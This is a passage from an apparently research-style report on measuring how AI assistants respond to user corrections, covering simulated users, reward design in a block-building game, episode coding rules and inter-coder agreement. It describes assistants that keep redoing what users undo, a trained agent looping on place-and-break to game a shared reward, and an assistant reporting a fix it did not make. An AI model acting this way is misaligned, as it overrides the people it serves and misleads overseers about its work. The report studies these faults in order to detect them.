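| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 21.4% / 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 21.2% / 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 21.2% / 9.4% |

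After a challenge, Sonnet and Opus increased their pushback at least as much as people did, but they objected far too often overall. Sol 6.1, Sonnet and Opus also objected more when responding to a position judged incorrect. Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, and the results for Haiku are too uncertain to distinguish it from either people or Luna 6.

To try to fix this, Huang showed Luna 6 how real people had replied in similar conversations. This brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still objected equally often whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's claim. Huang also tried telling it to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This made it less likely to dispute the user's own claims, but it still disputed the assistant's incorrect challenges almost as often as before.

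These comparisons have several weaknesses. Language models labelled the assistant's stance, the pushback and the correctness, and Huang collected no human labels under the study's own definitions. The main judge, Sol 6.1, also served as a simulator and belonged to the same family as Luna 6. Huang did not assign challenges and endorsements at random and selected them by different procedures, so the conversations may differ in other ways. Huang had not planned the analysis of correctness in advance.

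### What an assistant might learn from these users

Training with such a user could teach an assistant to misread people's objections. In Huang's data, Luna 6 is 2.3 times as likely to object after a challenge when the assistant is wrong as when it is right (48.8 divided by 21.1). People are only 1.2 times as likely, so a person's objection is weak evidence of a factual error. It may instead reflect a belief the person won't give up or a wish the assistant has missed.

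An assistant trained with Luna 6 might therefore learn to check its facts after an objection and carry on if it finds no error. That would be wrong when someone wants a shorter report or a different brand of toothpaste, because the assistant may have its facts right but still be pursuing the wrong goal. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained an assistant with a simulated user and then had people correct it. Chen similarly argues, also without training an agent, that simulated customers would reward sales agents for being too pushy.

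Huang's check weakens the inference. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether a sample of challenges was correct, the factor was 1.9 for both people and Luna 6. The difference after challenges may therefore arise partly because Luna 6 and the original judge treat the same claims as true. Huang didn't repeat this check for endorsements, where the factor under the original labels is 3.6 for Luna 6 and 1.7 for people.

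The effect of simulated users approving too much depends on how developers score the conversations. τ-bench bases the score on the final database, so a satisfied customer can't make up for a wrong booking. If the score were based on the simulated user's opinion, the agent that left the workspace empty could score as high as the one that delivered the files.

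## Why do average scores fail to show it?

A score for the finished result, such as τ-bench's, doesn't measure what the person had to do to get it. An assistant can put the same wrong block back ten times and still end up with a perfect house if the person removes it each time. The building game rewards every action, not just the finished house, but its total score doesn't show what the person had to do either.

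### Ten rounds that add up to zero

Let d be the edit distance to the goal house. Each step earns the distance before it minus the distance after it. (The formula that Laidlaw and colleagues print has the two terms the other way round, which contradicts their own description.) Over an episode of n steps, the rewards add up to

(d₁ − d₂) + (d₂ − d₃) + … + (dₙ − dₙ₊₁) = d₁ − dₙ₊₁.

In this telescoping sum, every middle distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain.

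Suppose the house is 100 changes away from completion. The assistant places a block in the unwanted fourth row, which raises the distance to 101 and lowers the return by one point. The person breaks the block, which restores the point. Ten such rounds leave the return unchanged but take up ten of the person's actions. If the pair then finishes the house, their return is 100, the same as if the assistant had followed the first correction.

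Designers often choose rewards of this kind on purpose. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied bonuses based on the change in a potential, a number assigned to each state, such as its closeness to a goal. They traced well-known faults in hand-designed bonuses to the lack of this form. If an agent gains a point for each step towards the goal but loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by going in circles. In the building game, a rule that rewarded right changes and ignored wrong ones would give the pair ten points for the ten rounds. Subtracting a point for each wrong change removes that incentive, but the rounds still don't lower the pair's score.

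An early version of the Minecraft assistant got into such a loop by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with PPO on the shared reward, it either built nothing or repeatedly placed and broke the same block, and both behaviors score zero without discounting.

### Discounting and the time limit

Training uses a discounted return, which does depend on the path. The researchers set γ to 0.95, so a reward counts for 5 percent less with each step of delay. A wrong block followed at once by its removal then earns −1 + 0.95 = −0.05. Ten rounds in a row cost

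0.05 · (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … + 0.95¹⁸) = 0.33,

or a third of a block. Even an endless series would cost only 0.51.

The delay can cause a larger loss. If work on the rest of the house has to wait for the 20 steps that these rounds take, every later reward is worth only 36 percent of what it would have been (0.95²⁰). Discounting therefore discourages the loop during training, provided that the training partner makes corrections.

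Changing the formula slightly, so that each step earns the distance before it minus γ times the distance after it, removes the dependence on the path again. The discounted sum then depends only on the first and last states and the number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, used a bonus of this form to train agents to navigate small grids. Agents earned almost nothing for completing a closed loop, but some with a narrow field of view still got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

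A time limit changes the undiscounted return only if it keeps the pair from finishing. If the pair finishes at step 600 of 1,500, the return is still 100 despite the ten wasted actions. If time runs out first, each wasted action may mean a missing block, so the ten rounds could lower the return by ten, or by more if the assistant would otherwise have done something useful. Time can also run out after the assistant places a wrong block but before the human removes it, which leaves the block standing.

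### Counting the person's actions

Counting what the person does reveals the cost, since ten rounds add ten actions. Averaging can then hide it again. Suppose an assistant saves the person 65 actions in nine episodes out of ten. In the tenth it keeps redoing what the person has undone, and the person needs 40 more actions than they would need alone. The average saving is

(9 · 65 − 40) / 10 = 54.5.

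An assistant that saved about 54 or 55 actions every time would have the same average score without ever hindering anyone. If the fault appears in only one episode in 100, the average saving is 63.95, which is hard to distinguish from 65.

Laidlaw and colleagues report averages of this kind for three assistants, with their planning model in place of a person. The first learned from 10,000 simulated solo games to predict a builder's next move without seeing the goal. The second is the first after further training on recordings of an expert helping people build. They trained the third with AssistanceZero.

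| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The AssistanceZero assistant saves the human 66 actions on average without leaving the house less complete. But the figures don't show how many of the human's 179 actions were corrections. The total would be the same whether the human made 179 placements, or made 139 placements and used the other 40 actions to remove blocks that the assistant kept putting back.

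Dividing the work by the number of actions doesn't help either. If the two percentages use the same scale, the human model contributed about 0.37 percent of the house per action both alone and alongside the AssistanceZero assistant, where its total was 66.6 percent. But breaking an unwanted block counts as much as placing a wanted one, so this ratio would stay the same even if the human model spent much of its time removing the assistant's blocks.

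The averages also don't show how much episodes differ. In the dilution example, the bad tenth raises the average number of human actions by 10.5, which is within the published margin of plus or minus 11 around 179.

The assistant's own share comes closest to revealing the fault. It was negative for some of the PPO assistants, so it evidently subtracts their wrong changes. If an assistant placed the same wrong block ten times and the person removed it each time, the assistant's share would fall by ten blocks, because the person gets the credit for the removals. However, it would fall just as much if the assistant placed ten wrong blocks in different places and accepted every correction. Training on such a score would also be risky. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions may have an incentive to keep the person from acting.

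### When only the person knows the goal

In these experiments, the researchers had the blueprint and could measure the distance to it. This was true even in their study with people, because they assigned each participant a house. In ordinary use, only the person knows the goal, so developers rely on substitutes such as whether the person completed the task, how long it took and how they rated the assistant.

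Task completion, completion time and helpfulness ratings can all look good after a person has given up on correcting the assistant. Someone who finishes the work alone has still completed the task, and someone who stops correcting may finish sooner. A single rating covers the whole session. In the building study, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and an expert human 4.0, but those ratings don't show what happened after a correction.

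Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about their use of conversational assistants for *Feedback by Design*. One participant said that the assistant apologised when prompted again and then repeated the same answer. Another stopped giving feedback once the assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice. Several accepted a poor reply and fixed it themselves because that was faster. Inexperienced participants often gave up because they didn't know they could give feedback. Interviews with 16 people can't establish how common any of this is, but they do show that there are several reasons why users give no feedback.

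A persistent assistant can even look better because people give up on correcting it. Suppose people stop after two failed corrections. An assistant that never changes course then receives two corrections per session, while one that follows every correction might receive five, because people find it worthwhile to keep correcting it. Judged by the number of corrections, the first assistant seems to need less supervision.

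*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes a student who was analysing data with a language model and told it not to use columns that didn't exist. The same kind of error kept coming back, and the student gave up and moved on. The researchers could follow the student's frustration because the student was thinking aloud. Moving on alone would not have revealed it, since a student whose correction had worked would also have moved on to the next question.

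Developers have tried to detect such cases from logs. For voice assistants, *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists signs of dissatisfaction such as interruptions, abandoned conversations and replies that begin with "I said". *TRACE* (2026) adds an abrupt change of topic, which may mean that the user gave up. Its method gives each sign a weight of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5, multiplies the weight by the confidence of the detection, and uses the highest product as the session's score. A session without an explicit sign, such as a thumbs-down, needs a score of at least 0.7 for further analysis. Signs with a weight of 0.5 can never reach that level, even together, because the method doesn't add them up. If a change of topic has the lowest weight, the method will miss a user who gives up quietly.

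Silence is sometimes easier to interpret. *Bsmooth* (2016) describes a data search tool in which workers who accept the default meaning of a term may be satisfied or just indifferent. Their choices differed from explicit ones by only about 5 percent. But someone who has tried and failed to correct an assistant has more reason to be dissatisfied than someone who accepts a default.

### Summaries that would expose the fault

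A program can search for repeated undos without anyone reading the episodes. In the building game, it would count how often the person breaks the assistant's blocks at each position. If the assistant places a block in the same position ten times and the person breaks it each time, that position has a count of ten, while ten unrelated mistakes would give ten positions a count of one each. For a coding agent, the program could count how often the user reverts the same lines.

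*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows that this kind of check is practical. Its grader reads an agent's log and flags faults such as repeating a write operation without checking whether the first attempt worked, even if the run passes the task's own test. But counting undos by position misses verbal corrections, as well as an assistant that leaves one gap but continues the fourth row elsewhere.

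Developers can also report the worst tenth of episodes alongside the average, which in the dilution example would put −40 next to 54.5. They should compare each episode with the same house built without an assistant, because otherwise the worst tenth may just contain the largest houses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent can still have a good average score.

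But the score for the worst tenth is also an average, so it can hide a rare fault. If the fault occurs in one episode in 100, the worst tenth contains one bad episode for every nine ordinary ones, and its average saving is again 54.5. An episode may also go badly for reasons other than this fault. Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions in *SWE-chat*, common problems included users ending the session early and agents doing work unrelated to the request.

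A more direct measure uses only the episodes in which the person made a correction. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 episodes contain a correction, and the assistant persists in 60 of them. It then persists in 6 percent of all episodes but 60 percent of those with a correction. Rabanser and colleagues similarly measure the severity of harm using only the tasks in which an agent violated a constraint. Measuring persistence this way requires written rules for what counts as a correction and what counts as persistence.

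This rate can mislead when developers compare assistants, because an assistant's behaviour affects when people correct it. A good assistant that makes mistakes only in difficult cases may persist after a larger share of corrections than a poor one that makes many simple mistakes and readily fixes them. Testing both in the same prepared situations avoids this problem.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues built such tests for Overcooked in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021). In one, the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent has to move out of the way. In another, the partner stands still, and the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work. Starting training from situations in recorded human games raised the agents' test scores overall. Their average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so a developer who looked only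 at the reward would have had no reason to keep the change.

A test for corrections could have a scripted partner break one of the assistant's wrong blocks, then check whether the assistant replaces it within the next 20 steps. Knott and colleagues discarded situations in which the right response was ambiguous, and the right response to a single broken block often is ambiguous. The partner could therefore break the block again if the assistant replaces it, and the test would count only what the assistant does after the second break.

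## How is an episode coded for the uptake of corrections?

Episode coding means using written rules to label which events in a recording were corrections and how the assistant responded to each, so that two people who study the same recording count the same things. Recordings of ordinary use need this coding because, unlike in a scripted test, nobody has fixed in advance what the partner does or what counts as a good response.

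A limited literature search, which did not cover robotics, found no published scheme for coding how assistive agents respond to corrections. The procedure below therefore combines parts of three schemes that cover schoolchildren's responses to their teachers, programmers' objections to coding agents, and agents' recovery from their own errors.

### Uptake in the classroom

Researchers on language teaching already used the term "uptake". Lyster and Ranta (1997), in *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, analysed 18.3 hours of lessons from four primary classrooms in the Montreal area, where children were learning French by using it for other subjects. In one lesson a child said "le girafe", with the wrong article, and the teacher repeated "Le girafe?" Under their rules, the reply "la girafe" would count as a repair, "le girafe" as the same error, and a bare "yes" as an acknowledgment. They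 had further codes for a hesitation, a different error, a partial repair and a reply that missed the teacher's point. If the lesson went on without a response to the correction, they coded it as no uptake.

Their "uptake" includes every reaction to the teacher, even a bare "yes". In this report, uptake means a change that does what the correction asked, which corresponds to their "repair". The definition makes a large difference, since 55 percent of the 686 teacher turns with feedback led to some reaction, but only 27 percent led to a repair.

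Repair rates also varied with the form of the feedback. Teachers mostly used recasts, in which they repeat what the child said without the error. Recasts led to a repair 18 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for turns in which the teacher prompted the child to find the right form. Lyster and Ranta suggest that recasts are ambiguous, because teachers also repeated correct sentences to confirm them. A broken block is similarly ambiguous, since it may be a correction or a slip. A coder should therefore record the channel of each correction and compare rates within a channel.

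*Patterns of Corrective Feedback and Uptake in an Adult ESL Classroom* (Panova and Lyster, 2002) applied the same categories to ten hours of English lessons for adults. *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research* (Lyster and Ranta, 2013) noted that later studies had found that uptake rates varied by setting. It also stressed that uptake is not evidence of learning, because Lyster and Ranta had coded only the turn right after the feedback. Coding an assistant's episodes this way would miss any relapse after that turn.

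### The procedure

1. Mark each correction in the recording, with its time and its channel (interruption, undo or verbal correction).
2. Write down what the correction asked for and what observable state would show that the assistant has done it. Do this before looking at the response.
3. Check that the assistant had an opportunity to repeat the corrected act. If it had none, leave the correction out of the count.
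4. Set a window, which is the number of steps within which a response counts, and keep it the same for all episodes.
5. Label the response within the window, then keep watching until the end of the episode for a relapse.
6. Record the delay before the response, and how often the person had already made the same correction.

| Label | What the assistant does | Example with the surplus fourth row |
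|---|---|---|
| Taken up | Does what the correction asked | Takes down the rest of the row |
| Partly taken up | Does some of it | Leaves the gap but adds a fourth row to other walls |
| Acknowledged only | Signals that it has received the correction but doesn't change its actions | Replies "understood" and puts the block back |
| Ignored | Neither acknowledges the correction nor changes its actions | Puts the block back |
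| Relapse | Takes up the correction, then returns to the corrected course | Takes down the row and rebuilds it later |

The label "ignored" refers only to what the assistant did, not to whether it registered the correction. A relapse comes after an uptake, so it should go in a separate column rather than overwrite the uptake label.

**Finding the corrections.** Interruptions and undo actions usually appear in the log, but a verbal correction can look like an ordinary request. The *SWE-chat* codebook has four categories for user messages. A "correction" supplies a fix, missing information or a new direction. A "rejection" refuses or reverts the work without giving a fix, and a "failure report" states that the result doesn't work. Everything else is "non-pushback", which means the session is proceeding normally. The first three categories all count as corrections here, because each signals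 that the agent's course is wrong.

The codebook lists "change the button color to blue" as an example of non-pushback. But the same words would be a correction if the user had already wanted a blue button and the agent had guessed grey. Coders therefore need the preceding conversation, which *SWE-chat* provides. The codebook covers only the user's message, so coders need separate rules for labelling the agent's response.

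**Writing down the request.** *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied ReInBench, a collection of 1,403 errors that language-model agents made in web and desktop tasks. In one, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. Each error has its own recovery criterion, an observable state which shows that the error no longer hinders the task. A coder can write the same kind of criterion for a correction. Writing it before looking at the response prevents the coder from adjusting the request to fit what the assistant did.

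An undo action isn't an explicit request, so the coder should write down a narrow reading and a broad one. For the broken block in the wall, the narrow reading is "no block here" and the broad one is "no fourth row". The assistant takes up the correction if it satisfies both readings, and partly takes it up if it satisfies only the narrow one. In a study where the researchers assigned the goal, the coder can take the broad reading from the blueprint. In ordinary use, the coder should infer it from context, or write "unclear" if that isn't possible.

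A coder has to check whether there was an opportunity to act on the correction. If a person stops an agent from sending the last email of a batch, the fact that it sends no more isn't evidence of uptake, because it had none left to send. Nor does a lack of uptake show that a learner ignored a correction if the learner had no time to respond. In about three quarters of the cases without uptake in the classroom study, the teacher had carried on with the lesson, which left the child no opportunity. Excluding those roughly 230 turns raises the share of feedback that led to a repair from 27 to about 40 percent. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of language models as long-term personal assistants, applies a similar filter. In one analysis of how models respond to feedback, 225 of 236 cases met its timing conditions.

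Coders have to decide how long after a correction a change still counts as uptake. The agents in ReInBench usually recovered from errors quickly, with a median of two steps in one set of tasks and three in the other, but the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps. In an *OptionWorld* episode, the model Grok got a piece of work back with a note that a field was missing (entry 73 in the log) and submitted the missing value at entry 92. With a window of ten entries, coders would have labelled this success a failure. With a very long window, they may count a change that the assistant made for an unrelated reason. Coders can label the responses with both a short window and a long one and report both results.

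**Separating words from actions.** Agents in ReInBench recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. In 172 of these recoveries (24 percent), no step in the record showed that the agent had recognised the error, so a coder who required a visible sign of recognition would miss them. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between their pages. It eventually selects the right product without commenting on the loop.

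An assistant can also register a correction accurately without acting on it. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained a small language model to list the user's current and withdrawn instructions before each reply. The list was correct in 92 percent of turns in one test, yet the replies complied with 26 percent of the withdrawn instructions that the researchers counted, compared with 11 percent for the untrained model. Coding uptake from the list would therefore have wrongly shown a large improvement.

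**Labelling partial responses.** An assistant may do what the user now wants but leave traces of what it was doing before. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models revise their answers, 472 of the 2,388 responses that adopted the user's new target still showed the old one. Whether that makes an answer unusable depends on the task, so the coder should record which traces remained.

An assistant may also replace its error with a different one, for example by moving a misplaced window to another wrong spot one block to the left. This satisfies the narrow reading, so the correction counts as partly taken up, but the coder should add the note "different error", as Lyster and Ranta did. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) similarly labels answers to factual questions as correct, wrong in a new way or wrong in the old way. After one type of challenge to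 its answer, Claude gave the correct answer in 13 percent of cases and a new wrong one in 38.6 percent. Without the distinction, these new errors would look like a refusal to change.

### A coded episode

In this invented episode from the building game, the person wants walls three blocks high and an open doorway. The assistant builds a fourth row on one wall and later puts a single glass block in the doorway. The window for responses is 20 steps, and the episode ends at step 150.

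| Step | Correction (all by undo) | Request | Response | Label | Delay | Earlier corrections of the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Breaks one block of the fourth row | No fourth row | Breaks the other five blocks, steps 42 to 46 | Taken up | 2 steps to the first change, 6 to the last | 0 |
| 90 | Removes the glass block | Nothing in the doorway | Puts it back at step 93 | Ignored | – | 0 |
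| 96 | Removes the glass block again | Nothing in the doorway | Leaves the doorway empty | Taken up | – | 1 |

The assistant could reach the wall and the doorway for the rest of the episode, so it could have repeated the corrected act each time, but it did not relapse. The last correction was a request to refrain from something, which has no moment of completion, so the coder records no delay for it. The coder can apply the label only when the window closes at step 116.

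Uptake is 2 of 3 corrections, or 67 percent. Counting only first corrections excludes the second removal of the glass and lowers uptake to 1 of 2, or 50 percent.

The rate over all corrections depends partly on the person's patience. If the person had given up after the first removal, uptake would have been 1 of 2. If the assistant had put the glass back nine times and left it off only after the tenth removal, uptake would have been 2 of 11. The rate for first corrections is 1 of 2 in all these versions, so it is better for comparing assistants. But it does not distinguish an assistant that needs two removals from one that needs ten, so the table has a column for earlier corrections.

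The coder also has to decide when a repeated mistake is a new event. Duan and colleagues count repeated failed attempts as one event and start a new event if an error returns after a verified recovery. Coding corrections this way would hide a relapse unless the coder linked the new event to the old one. In a later analysis, they link errors this way by pairing each error an agent recovered from with every later error in the same recording. Of the 613 pairs, 200 contained two errors of the same type.

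### What would have happened without the correction

After the second removal, the assistant left the doorway empty, but it might have done so anyway. It may have moved on to the roof, or something the person built elsewhere may have changed its estimate of the plan. A rate of uptake therefore needs a baseline, which is how often the assistant makes the same change when nobody corrects it.

In ReInBench, the baseline was high: agents recovered from 52 percent of the errors without outside help. If a person had stepped in after each error, a coder could have credited the person with many recoveries that would have happened anyway. The baseline also differs between assistants. On one set of tasks, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9 percent of its errors, while one running on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 percent. A coder who compared the two only after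 corrections could mistake this difference for a difference in uptake.

In a simulation, researchers can measure the baseline directly by copying the episode at the moment before the correction and running the copy without it. If the correction is an undo action, the copy should still lose the block, because otherwise the two versions would differ in the state of the building as well as in the correction. The game can delete the glass block without recording that the person broke it. The two versions then differ only in what the assistant could learn from the person's action.

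Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant leaves the doorway empty in 70 of 100 cases after the person removes the glass, and in 50 of 100 copies in which the game deletes it. The correction then made a difference in 20 cases out of the 50 that would otherwise have gone wrong, or 40 percent. With u for the rate after corrections and b for the baseline, the general formula is

(u − b) / (1 − b) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

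This assumes that a correction never makes the assistant replace a block it would otherwise have left off.

Nobody can rerun a recording of ordinary use in this way, so the coder has to look for matched moments in which the assistant made a similar mistake at a similar point and the person did nothing. People are less likely to step in when they see the assistant already fixing its mistake, so the matched moments will probably include more mistakes that the assistant fixes by itself. If so, the baseline is too high, and the correction appears to achieve less than it does.

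Counting relapses also requires a baseline, because a reply can satisfy a withdrawn rule by chance. If a user withdraws a rule against commas and the next short reply contains none, the assistant may not be following the old rule. Varshney and Yadav measured how often the model's replies satisfied each rule when nobody had asked for it, and counted relapses only for rules satisfied by chance at most 10 percent of the time. They also excluded any old rule that the new one implies. For example, if a user lowers a limit from 100 words to 80, any reply that meets the new limit also meets the old one, so it shouldn't count as a relapse.

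### Agreement between coders

Written rules leave room for judgement, so at least two people should code part of the material independently. Suppose two coders each label the same 50 corrections as "taken up" or "not taken up".

| | Coder B: taken up | Coder B: not taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: taken up | 30 | 4 |
| Coder A: not taken up | 4 | 12 |

They agree on 42 of the 50, or 0.84. Part of that agreement would arise by chance, because both use "taken up" for most events. Each coder applies it 34 times out of 50, or 0.68, and the other label 0.32 of the time. If they distributed their labels at random in these proportions, they would agree with probability

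0.68² + 0.32² = 0.462 + 0.102 = 0.565.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

κ = (0.84 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.63.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula has the same form as the baseline formula, with chance agreement in place of the change that would have happened anyway. The result is imprecise because there are only 50 events, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.87.

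Kappa is most useful when one label is rare, as persistence may well be. If both coders label 46 events "taken up" and each labels two more "not taken up" that the other labels "taken up", they agree on 92 percent of the 50 events but on no case of persistence. Chance agreement is 92.3 percent, so kappa is slightly below zero.

For *SWE-chat*, two people refined the codebook on ten messages until they agreed on every label, then independently labelled 90 more. They agreed on 80 of these (kappa 0.83). With the three kinds of pushback merged into one label, they agreed on 85 (kappa 0.89), so half of their ten disagreements were about the kind of pushback and half were about whether there was any. Recalculating agreement with similar labels merged is also worth doing for the five response labels, because ordinary kappa gives a disagreement between "taken up" and "partly taken up" the same weight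 as one between "taken up" and "ignored".

Judging a whole session was harder. When the two raters scored the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100, their intraclass correlation was only 0.50. This coefficient measures agreement between numerical ratings and equals 1 when they match exactly. It isn't directly comparable with kappa, but the gap is a reason to code single events rather than ask for an overall impression.

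Kappa also requires the coders to label the same list of events. If one coder finds 50 corrections and the other finds 60, the disagreement over the extra ten doesn't appear in the table. Coders should therefore search the recording separately, report how many corrections both found, and settle on a common list before labelling the responses. Coders can also work by discussion from the start. Lyster and Ranta's two coders consulted a third person where necessary until they agreed. This produces one set of labels but doesn't measure how far two people would agree if they worked alone.

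### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of episodes by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model apply the codebook. *SWE-chat* tested several models on 100 messages whose labels the two human coders had settled together. The most accurate model chose the same category as the humans for 74 percent of messages and agreed with them on whether there was any pushback for 83 percent. But it was expensive to run, because each message needs the whole preceding conversation as context. The researchers instead used a much cheaper model, which scored 67 and 79 percent on the same two measures, and they advise further checks before anyone relies on its output.

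Errors of this size distort rates in a predictable way. Suppose one assistant persists after 20 percent of corrections and another after 10 percent, and the coder mislabels 21 percent of cases in each direction. The measured rates are then

0.20 · 0.79 + 0.80 · 0.21 = 0.33 and 0.10 · 0.79 + 0.90 · 0.21 = 0.27.

Both rates are too high because there are more cases of uptake to mislabel than cases of persistence. The gap between the assistants shrinks from ten percentage points to six. If a model makes more mistakes with one assistant, perhaps because one writes more confident messages, the comparison could even rank the two in the wrong order. Detecting this requires a hand-coded sample from each assistant.

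For ReInBench, two language models annotated the errors separately, and three researchers checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers went through the entire recording again and discussed it until they agreed. The researchers could see the models' labels and explanations while checking, which saves time but may lead a reviewer to accept a plausible mistake, especially one that both models made.

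In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of assistants for older adults, three people independently coded 60 sessions. The researchers gave a language model 24 of the sessions as worked examples and tested it on the other 36. The people who settled the reference labels did not see the model's labels, so the model's labels could not influence the standard used to measure its accuracy.

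The assistant's own words can also mislead a model that codes uptake. If the assistant writes "Fixed, the header is gone now", the model may code the correction as taken up without checking the file. One precaution is to code each response twice. The model first gets only the correction, the written request and the assistant's actions, and codes whether the assistant did what was asked. It then gets the assistant's messages and codes whether the assistant acknowledged the correction. None of these studies tested this precaution.

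A short program can check whether a reply follows some instructions, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. Varshney and Yadav used only instructions of this kind, so they needed neither a language model nor a person to label the replies. A program can also detect when an assistant restores what the user has undone, so people and language models are needed mainly for verbal corrections.

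## What do assistants do when they are corrected, in studies and in daily use?

Few studies record what an assistant did after each correction. Most record related measures, such as how people rated the assistant, whether they finished the task or how often they objected.

### Building with people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the AssistanceZero assistant with 16 people, who could break its blocks and see what it did next. Each participant got a different house and built it five times, and none of the houses had been used in training. The first build was practice. In the other four, participants worked alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with the assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with an experienced human player.

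People build a house faster when they have built it before, so the researchers rotated the order of the four conditions. They told participants nothing about the three helpers, not even whether they differed.

Participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 ± 0.3 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.1 ± 0.4 for the AssistanceZero assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (90 percent confidence intervals). They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when working alone.

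Participants' favourable comments on how the assistant learned from one or two broken blocks are good evidence that it can take up corrections from real people, but they don't show how often it did so or how often it put a block back instead. The phrase "one or two" also leaves unclear whether the assistant persisted after a first correction. If it changed course only after the second break, it persisted after the first, unless the participant broke both blocks before it had a chance to respond.

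A study of this size can also miss a fault that affects few people. If one user in ten had an assistant that kept redoing what they undid, a random sample of 16 people would include none of those users 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶).

The low rating for the imitation-trained assistant is weak evidence about how it responds to corrections. In simulation it built only about 3 percent of the house, so participants probably had little to correct.

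The conditions were also favourable, because participants had a transparent plan in front of them and had already built the house once, so they rarely had reason to break a block by mistake. Someone building from a vague idea would make more slips and change more details, so each broken block would be weaker evidence of a wrong guess. The game records every block that a player places or breaks, so if the logs still exist, a coder could work out the missing rate without new participants.

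### Steering against the assistance

People can sometimes reach their goal even when the assistant never takes up a correction, because they learn to work against it. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, studied this in shared control, where a person and a program steer the same robot at once. The program guesses the goal from the person's steering, using Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model, and chooses a direction that fits its guess. The robot's motion is a weighted mix of the two:

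motion = w · u + (1 − w) · a.

Here u is the person's input, a is the program's input, and w is the person's share of control. Such programs are usually built on the assumption that people steer the same way with or without assistance.

In the main experiment, passers-by in a public space used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups full of sweets. They steered the arm horizontally, then pressed a button to start a steady descent, during which they could still steer. The gripper closed at a fixed height, whether or not a cup was there. The program considered three possible goals, which were arbitrary points in a triangle around the cups. Neither cup was among them, so its guess was always wrong. Unlike the arm that Bobu and colleagues tested, this one did not estimate how well its goals explained the person's input, so it never stopped pulling toward its guess.

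Thirty people each made four attempts with equal shares of control. The researchers then made the next four attempts easier for those who had succeeded at most once and harder for those who had succeeded at least three times.

| Attempts | Person's share of control | Speed | People | Cups grasped | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.5 | normal | 30 | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
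| Last four, easier | 0.8 | half | 16 | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
| Last four, unchanged | 0.5 | normal | 9 | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
| Last four, harder | 0.2 | 1.5 times normal | 5 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

Every participant got a cup at least once. Nobody tried the task without the misdirected assistance, so the results don't show how much the assistance hindered them. The jump to 95 percent could have several causes, since these 16 people had more control, a slower arm and practice from four attempts.

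The pull is harder to resist than a steady wind because a correction can switch the program's guess from one wrong goal to another, which reverses the pull. Suppose the program considers only two goals, both wrong, one to the left of the cup and one to the right. The arm is above the cup, and the program gives the left-hand goal a probability of 0.7, so it pulls left. The person pushes right to hold the arm in place. With β = 1, and a value of 1 for moving straight towards a goal and −1 for moving straight away, someone who wants the right-hand goal is e², or 7.4, times as likely to push right as someone who wants the left-hand one. The probability of the left-hand goal falls to 0.24, and the program starts pulling right. The person then has to push left.

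In the harder version, the person's strongest push counts for 0.2 and the program's full pull for 0.8, so pushing back can't hold the arm still. Even so, the five people at this level got a cup in half of their attempts. They presumably succeeded by shifting the program's guess until it pulled in the direction they wanted, or by timing the descent so that the arm was over a cup when it closed.

Several participants said they looked for a position where the arm would stay put and started the descent from there. Others first moved the arm around to see how it responded. These test movements aren't aimed at a goal, but a program that assumes people always steer towards their goal will infer one from them.

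Aronson and Short also found that people improved with practice. Over both sets of four attempts, participants averaged 0.3 more successes in the last two attempts of each set than in the first two (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56). The evidence for longer-term learning is weaker. The nine people who stayed at the same level had each succeeded twice in the first set, for a total of 18 successes in 36 attempts, and they succeeded 16 times in the second. But the researchers had turned the triangle of wrong goals around between the sets, which may have cancelled some of what participants had learned.

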